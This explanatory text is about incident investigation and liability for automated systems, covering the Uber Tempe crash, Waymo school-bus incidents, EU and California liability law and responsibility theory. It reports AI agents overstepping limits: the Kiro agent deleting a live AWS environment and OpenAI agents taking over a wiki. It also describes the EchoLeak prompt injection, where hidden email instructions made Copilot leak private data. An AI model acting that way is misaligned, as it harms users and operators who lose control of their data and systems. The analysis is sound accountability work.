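The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She started steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system, but the tablet had recorded no interaction at that time. Records from a streaming service showed that a television show had been playing on her account throughout the trip.

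According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The car's video makes the road look darker than it was, so investigators visited the site at night. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. The officer had an easier task than the operator, because he or she was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

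Her inattention was also a predictable result of the job. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as it becomes more reliable, an effect called *automation complacency*. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds.

About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. If two operators each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. The actual benefit of a second operator might have been smaller, because that operator's job involved a laptop. It might also have been larger, because it is harder to watch television beside a colleague.

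Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. It also had no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations acted as safety manager without experience in that field.

### Assigning the findings to components

The table shows which component of the agent or its surroundings each main finding concerns. "Design" means rules that engineers wrote, rather than behaviour the system learned.

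| Finding | Component |
|---|---|
| The classification kept changing | Policy, and possibly training data |
| The system discarded past positions | Design |
| The system did not expect crossings away from a crosswalk | Design |
| The system delayed braking and would not brake hard just to soften a crash | Design |
| Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Design |
| Herzberg crossed at night, away from a crosswalk | Environment |
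| The operator was looking down | Environment |
| Uber used one operator and supervised her poorly | Company |
| Arizona did not review test plans | Regulator |

The entry for training data is uncertain because the board's report does not describe the data Uber used to train its system. A shortage of examples of people pushing bicycles could explain the unstable classification, but so could a weakness in the network or the sensors. Testing the training-data explanation would require retraining the system, as with CoinRun.

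Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to expect this, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But the company had not designed its software to account for such crossings.

The operator was part of the driving system's environment, since the system could not control her. But Uber chose her task and was responsible for supervising her, so an investigation limited to the system and its immediate surroundings would have missed the company's part in the crash.

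### The probable cause and the recommendations

The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture": poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona by overseeing testing weakly.

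This wording gives the operator the most prominent place, but none of the board's six recommendations was about disciplining her. It asked:

- the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate them
- Arizona to require applications that deal with crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review them
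- the association of state motor vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same
- Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

The board also didn't recommend new driving software. Uber had changed its software and restored the second operator by the time the report appeared. The board cannot force anyone to carry out its recommendations.

### How the board investigates

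The NTSB uses a *party system*, in which it invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge to help gather evidence. The parties at Tempe were Uber, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transport department. The system gives investigators access to people who understand the equipment, but those people may work for an organisation that is partly at fault. The board does the final analysis on its own and excludes lawyers and insurers from the parties.

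Independent recordings also help. Investigators compared Uber's data on the car's movements with data from Volvo's control units and found that they agreed. They could check the operator's account against the tablet and the streaming records, which nobody could do for Mythos 5's statements about what it believed.

The National Transportation Safety Board does not assign legal blame. Federal regulations describe its investigations as having "no formal issues and no adverse parties", and the law prevents anyone from using its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. Companies therefore have less reason to withhold information. The board can also name several causes without deciding how much each party owes.

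### Missing constraints instead of a broken part

The car reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash, and its brakes, tyres and lights were sound. Much of what it did wrong followed from its design. *Systems-safety analysis*, which the engineer Nancy Leveson helped to develop, suits accidents like this because it looks for missing constraints instead of a broken part. An investigator lists the conditions that must hold for the system to be safe, for example that something must stop the car for a person in the road. For each condition that failed, the investigator asks who or what should have ensured it and why that did not happen.

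Several safeguards could have reduced the risk of the Tempe crash, but Uber restricted its software's braking, switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, removed the second operator and rarely checked the one who remained. Arizona did not ask for a safety plan. Each decision had a reason and might have been tolerable alone, but each made the car more dependent on one person watching the road.

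Critics often object that this kind of analysis spreads blame so widely that nobody has to act. With six missing protections, everyone responsible for one can point to the other five. The objection is fair when a report ends by blaming something like "poor safety culture", which nobody can fix directly. The NTSB partly avoided the problem by addressing each recommendation to a named organisation and asking for a specific action.

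Another weakness is that an investigator can always find more missing constraints after an accident, so each one has to be tested by asking whether adding it would have changed the outcome. For example, Uber often failed to follow its drug-testing policy and never tested this operator. The board found no sign that drugs had impaired her, so enforcing the policy would probably not have saved Herzberg. The board treated the lapse as evidence of how Uber managed safety overall. By contrast, a second operator or Volvo's automatic braking could well have prevented the death.

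### The criminal case

Only the car's operator was held criminally responsible. In March 2019, eight months before the board published its findings about Uber, the Yavapai County prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

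This result doesn't contradict the board's findings, because a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person or company committed a crime. But a conviction may reveal little about how to prevent another crash. Punishing this operator would not have re-enabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking or made the software keep a record of a pedestrian's earlier positions.

### Waymo cars and school buses

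The board is now investigating cars with no operator inside. After a Waymo robotaxi passed a school bus in Atlanta in September 2025, NHTSA responded by opening a federal evaluation with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Schools in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 similar incidents by late 2025. According to The Robot Report, five of them happened after Waymo had assured the school district that software updates would solve the problem.

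Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December to update their software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the defect sometimes caused cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus to set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

A later incident had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus picking up students in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt.

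School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstated the case in its headline, because the board had published only preliminary facts and had not yet determined the probable cause. The assistant's wrong answer very likely contributed, but it does not explain why the car needed assistance or why one mistaken reply could send it past an extended stop arm. Investigators would also need to know what the assistant could see. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the signals may have been hard to notice, or drivers may have ignored them.

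The board has since added a 25 March incident to the investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

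This is strong evidence that the update was not enough, but it doesn't show that it did nothing. Some of the later incidents may have come from wrong answers by remote assistants, which the update might not have addressed. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Citations are an imperfect measure because they cover only violations that somebody detects and penalises, and school buses run much less in summer.

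In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, or until 2027 or early 2028. Waymo and NHTSA have had to act before then, with less complete evidence.

### A framework for AI agent incidents

Investigators of software agents need a similar way to organise evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose three groups of causes:

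- *System factors* come from development and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, feedback, learning methods, standing instructions and the scaffold.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use. They include an unclear task, a faulty tool, or a web page with malicious instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

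Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, and the other two groups help explain them. The boundaries between the groups are loose. For example, a reward is part of the system but also describes the task, so investigators using the framework can put it in whichever group helps them find a repair.

The framework's main example is EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. The scaffold's failure to filter the email was a system factor, and the email itself was a contextual factor. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would need the full inputs and outputs, the model's written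 reasoning, and documents describing Microsoft's defences and its fix for the flaw.

Different records help identify different causes. The user's request and the web pages an agent read are evidence about context, and a log of changes to the model is evidence about the system. The agent's written reasoning and actions can be evidence about all three groups of causes.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact model and system version, basic details of the tools, settings such as random seeds, and logs with sensitive parts removed. Developers should keep fuller records for investigators: every input and output of the model and scaffold, the state of the tools before and after the incident, and a history of changes to training data, feedback and learning methods. For serious incidents, investigators may also need secure access to the same version of the model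 to rerun it.

Many of these records existed at Tempe.

| Record | Tempe |
|---|---|
| Inputs, decisions and actions | Sensor data, classifications, predicted paths and planned actions, with times |
| Written reasoning | None, though the predicted paths served a similar purpose |
| System version and design | Exact software version and braking rules |
| Ability to rerun the system | Simulations by Uber and Volvo, not by the board |
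| State of the tools | Tablet data, but nothing from Volvo's disabled safety system |
| Training data and feedback | Not discussed in the board's report |

The records were best for the final seconds before the crash and poorest for the system's training. Investigators could use them to recommend better supervision and more backup protection, but not to explain why the system kept changing its classification. With the same kinds of records, an investigator could explain less about a language-model agent's failure, because much more of the agent's behaviour comes from training and much less from rules that people can read.

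Keeping full logs indefinitely would create privacy risks and storage costs, so Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins or if the agent does risky work, such as handling money. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would normally store nothing, which might make a thorough investigation impossible however serious the incident.

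The framework also has no clear place for management decisions, such as Uber's removal of the second operator. Records of supervision matter as much as records of the agent. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, but it recorded a video check only when the check found a violation. Nobody could therefore calculate how common phone use was, or tell whether Uber caught only 18 operators because most were careful or because supervisors rarely checked.

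## Who must fix the fault and who must pay

The party that can fix a fault, the party to blame for it and the party that must pay for the harm can all be different. Only the car's operator faced criminal charges over the Tempe crash, but she could not have carried out any of the NTSB's recommendations.

### Matching causes to repairs

The table shows who can usually make each repair. The *deployer* is the company that puts an agent to use, which may not be the company that trained it.

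| Cause | Repair | Who can usually make it |
|---|---|---|
| Data gap | Add the missing situations and retrain | Model developer, with help from a data supplier |
| Misspecified reward | Correct the reward, remove training examples it has spoiled, and retrain | Model developer, or the supplier of the tests or ratings |
| Faulty scaffold | Change the instructions, tools or permissions | Deployer |
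| Faulty environment | Repair the website, simulator or network | Environment operator |
| Unclear request or poor supervision | Give clearer instructions and check the work | User, or the deployer that trains and supervises users |
| Chance | Add sensors or backup protection, or restrict where the agent works | Deployer or environment operator |

Only someone with access to the training process can make the first two repairs. A deployer that discovers a data gap in a model it rents can restrict the agent's tasks or add an instruction, as OpenAI did when it told GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid goblins. That may be the quickest way to prevent harm, but it leaves the fault in the model for every other customer.

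The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whether or not they did anything wrong, because this gives them a reason to act. Suppose the maker of the cold-store robot had promised that it could handle ice. The warehouse owner could still spread grit on the floor for much less than it would cost to redesign the robot, so the owner is best placed to prevent the next fall. Because the maker broke its promise, a contract or a court could have the owner spread the grit and the maker pay for it.

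Naming the responsible company doesn't identify who inside it must act. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

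### What makes an AI product defective in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The directive extends the definition of a product to software, including AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

Under Article 7, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, other products likely to be connected to it, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A safer later version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. For example, Uber's improved software of September 2018 would not alone have proved a defect in the version running in the car that hit Herzberg.

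The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not which part of the training produced the defect. A robot that speeds down ramps into people is defective whether the fault lies in its reward or its data.

That distinction matters more when companies divide the compensation among themselves. The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the whole product, unless the component's maker proves that the defect was caused by the product's design or by the product maker's instructions. A company that supplies a language model could therefore try to prove that its customer's scaffold caused the defect. The injured person can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others. It is less clear whether a company that supplies only training data is liable, because the directive covers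 software but not information as such.

A deployer can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, for instance by retraining a model in a way that changes its risks, and then offers it to others. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable too.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property or data used only for work. It does not cover financial loss without any such harm. ActuIA contrasts the directive with the terms for JPMorgan's AI agent, which make the client bear the agent's losses. Under the directive, a company cannot use its terms to escape liability for injuries, but the directive would not help a client whose agent made a bad trade.

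### Helping a claimant who cannot see inside the system

Suppose a delivery robot in an apartment building knocks down a resident at the bottom of a ramp. The resident knows nothing about the robot's reward or training data, and the manufacturer has the records. If the resident sues and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

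According to the directive's recitals (Council of the EU, 2024), this evidence can include documents the company has to compile specially. A court may also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. The company can request evidence from the resident on similar terms.

The directive then allows the court to presume some of what the resident would otherwise have to prove.

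| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company does not disclose the evidence it was required to | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

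The law treats a product that cannot keep legally required logs as breaking a safety rule. This gives companies a reason to build in the logging that investigators need.

The last row matters most for learned agents. Training records might show that the robot was never trained on ramps, but the resident could not retrain it to prove that this caused the collision. According to the Council's text, the resident must show that the causal link is likely, but does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its characteristics make the link harder to prove.

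The directive gives no number for "likely". As the sepsis examples showed, even perfect trial data may give only a range of probabilities for a single case, such as one third to 1. A court would then have to decide which assumptions were reasonable.

The company can rebut every presumption, for example by showing that the resident had stepped out so late that no robot could have stopped. It also has a *development risk defence* if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Moving the coin in a few levels could have revealed the CoinRun agent's fault, so a company whose product had a similar fault would struggle to use this defence.

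A manufacturer normally avoids liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product's release. But it remains liable for later defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. A developer that can retrain or update its agent remotely can therefore be liable for defects that arise after release.

### Where the directive applies

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) changed this from 9 December, which remains the deadline for national laws. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification through an update or continued learning can make one count as new.

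In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three of the 27 member states with finished laws, twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany has since finished its law, which applies from 9 December according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, but courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

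National laws will differ too. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier to obtain the presumptions for difficult cases, though it is unclear whether the directive permits this.

The directive does not cover Hugging Face's losses from the attack, because it compensates only people, not companies. It also exempts a developer that proves it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which could protect OpenAI from claims over its internal research model.

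The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate where Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. One Green member wanted the rules to cover testing and development. A centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. The AI Act can require precautions and reports, but a person injured by an AI system needs a liability law to claim compensation.

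### Reporting before the cause is certain

Article 73 of the AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Indirect harm includes harm that results when people act on a system's advice. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading, the doctor's decision does not remove the link between the system and the harm.

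The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The longest it can take depends on the harm:

- 15 days after learning of the incident in most cases
- 10 days for a death, where suspecting a causal link is enough to require a report
- 2 days for a widespread breach of the law or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

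These limits are too short for most of the methods in the earlier sections. Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up in July, and only in September also blamed faults in its models. The Act therefore lets a provider send an incomplete report first. The provider must then investigate, but before informing the authorities it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

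The reporting duty in Article 73 appears to have formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date before the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows no separate new date for Article 73. But the duty will probably have little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems begin, on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

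Article 55 already places a separate duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes a report that OpenAI sent the Commission after OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki, but doubts that the event was serious enough to require one. The code of practice that OpenAI signed states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes doubtful cases less risky to report. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

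The Commission wants incident reporting under Article 73 of the EU AI Act both to detect risks early and to ensure accountability. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studied nine safety-critical industries and found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because a company that fears a fine has less reason to volunteer information. In US aviation, NASA runs the voluntary reporting system because it doesn't regulate airlines. Under Article 73, companies report to the same authorities that enforce the Act, so the system may work better for accountability than for learning.

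### California's bar on blaming an autonomous AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars civil defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The maker of the delivery robot, for example, could not escape liability by saying that the robot itself decided to speed down the ramp.

Under AB 316, the company can still dispute that the robot caused the injury, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else shared the fault. The injured person must still prove a claim under ordinary law, such as negligence. Unlike the EU directive, AB 316 does not make a careful manufacturer liable or help the injured person prove the claim.

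A company is barred from arguing that the robot chose to do it, but may still be able to argue that nobody could have predicted that training would produce this behaviour. Whether the behaviour was foreseeable would depend on what tests a careful developer would have run, and evidence from earlier cases could help a claimant. After CoinRun, for example, a company would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen that an agent may learn the wrong goal if two goals always coincide in training.

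### How a jury divided fault between Tesla and a driver

One night in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

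McGee accepted some of the blame but told the court he had trusted Autopilot to brake for obstacles. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored their attention poorly and oversold the system's abilities. Tesla replied that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

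In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and set compensation at about $129 million. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million of that. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

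The jury's percentages are a judgment about fault, not a measurement of cause. The crash probably would not have happened if McGee had watched the road, and it might not have happened if Autopilot had refused to operate there or had stopped the car. Any of these changes could have prevented all of the harm, so the 33% does not mean that a better Autopilot would have prevented a third of it.

A court applying the EU directive would divide the compensation differently. If it found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims all of it, three times its share in Florida, because McGee was a third party whose fault would not reduce Tesla's liability. Tesla could then try to recover part of the money from McGee under national law. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages. If McGee had been the injured claimant, the court could have reduced the award because of McGee's fault.

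The case also shows why disclosure matters. Tesla said for years that it did not have key data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, and the jury saw it.

### The disputed cause of an AWS outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment.

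Amazon called the cause "user error, not AI error". It said an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, Kiro asks for approval by default, and any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It also said the outage affected only one service in one region, which customers use to track their costs. Afterwards it introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

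Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, so they were a cause. But Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same mistake doesn't show that Kiro's choice was reasonable. Amazon could test this by resampling Kiro's decision from just before the deletion, and by giving the same task and permissions to other agents and to experienced engineers. If most of them chose a safer repair, Kiro's policy would share the fault. If most of them also deleted the environment, the task or the system's design would be a better explanation. Amazon didn't describe any such test in its public explanation.

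Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that cleared the agent. But Amazon also developed and deployed the agent, ran its environment and employed its user, so the explanation it chose made little difference to who should fix the fault. The explanation could matter much more if the same thing happened to a customer, who might have to argue with Amazon about whether the permissions or the agent had caused the loss.

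### Measuring a degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure responsibility when several causes contribute to an outcome. Suppose that $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on one particular cause. That cause's *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Their example is an election with two candidates and eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, a voter could change the result only if five others had already switched sides, making the vote 6 to 5. Each voter's responsibility is therefore 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5 to begin with, each of the six voters on the winning side has a responsibility of 1.

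At least 12 in every 100 of the cold-store robot's runs fail unless the developers correct both the reward and the data. In those runs, correcting the reward would help only if the data had changed too, so $k$ is 1 and each fault has a responsibility of 1/2. In a run where either repair would be enough, each fault has a responsibility of 1. Degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to 1 (in the 11 to 0 vote they add up to 11/6), so they cannot be used directly as shares of a bill.

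Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, because it depends on what a person believed before acting. The *degree of blame* is the average responsibility over the situations the person thought possible:

$$\text{blame}=\sum_i \Pr(i)\,r_i$$

Here $\Pr(i)$ is the probability the person assigned to situation $i$, and $r_i$ is the person's responsibility in it. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the person who fires that bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but all ten shooters have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a data supplier might be highly responsible for a crash but carry little blame if it had no reason to expect anyone to use its data in a car.

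One objection is that the formula counts changes without accounting for how likely or reasonable they were. Persuading a driver to look up and redesigning a car each count as one change. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) also found that people judging members of a team considered both how close each member had come to changing the result and how important each member's contribution had seemed beforehand.

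Like the Shapley value, the degree of responsibility depends on how the investigator divides up the causes. If the investigator counted the robot's missing ramp data as two necessary batches, the reward's responsibility in the runs that need every repair would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. The measure is most useful for showing how many safeguards stood between one party's mistake and the harm, but a court still has to judge what each party should have done.

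### Whether learning machines leave nobody responsible

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can leave nobody fairly responsible for what they do. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and know enough to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning may follow rules that neither its maker nor its operator chose or could have predicted. It would then be unjust to blame the maker or the operator, and the machine itself is not a suitable target. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

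The earlier cases support one part of this argument. OpenAI did not intend its models to talk about goblins, and no single engineer could have foreseen that they would. But someone can be at fault for taking a risk even if they did not foresee its exact result. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its testers had said that the update felt slightly off, and Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Both companies controlled the tests, the release and the safeguards, though not each output.

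*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) goes further, arguing that our ordinary practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with such machines. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the problem is real but has several parts. It may be unclear who deserves blame, who can explain what happened, which public body must answer for it, or who has a duty to prevent future harm. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

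Compensation is the easiest problem to solve, because a law can make a company pay without proof that anyone deserves blame. The EU directive does this for the harms it covers, although its development risk defence leaves a small version of Matthias's gap for defects that nobody could have discovered. Compensation cannot satisfy a victim's family who want someone punished. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, warns that people may then look for a scapegoat.

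### The person nearest the machine

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who is blamed for a failure despite having had limited control over the automated system involved. Blaming that person protects the system and the reputation of the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where confusing instruments misled the operators, and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where the pilots suddenly had to take over after the autopilot disconnected.

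Experimental evidence suggests that people judge this way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in cars in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

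The idea can be misused to excuse real negligence. The Tempe operator would have had time to prevent the crash if she had been watching the road, and a show was playing on her phone. McGee chose to reach for a phone in a moving car. Both had more control than the pilots in Elish's example, so it was fair to blame them in part. The Tempe criminal case blamed only the operator, while the Miami jury also held the manufacturer responsible.

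To tell a negligent supervisor from a moral crumple zone, an investigator can ask whether an ordinary, competent person in the same position would have had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. For the Kiro outage, the investigator would need to know whether the engineer knew how broad the permissions were, and whether Kiro gave any warning before it deleted the environment. "User error" is a fair description if the engineer knowingly approved the deletion, but if the engineer had no reason to expect it, using that term blames the person with the least control over either the agent or the permissions.
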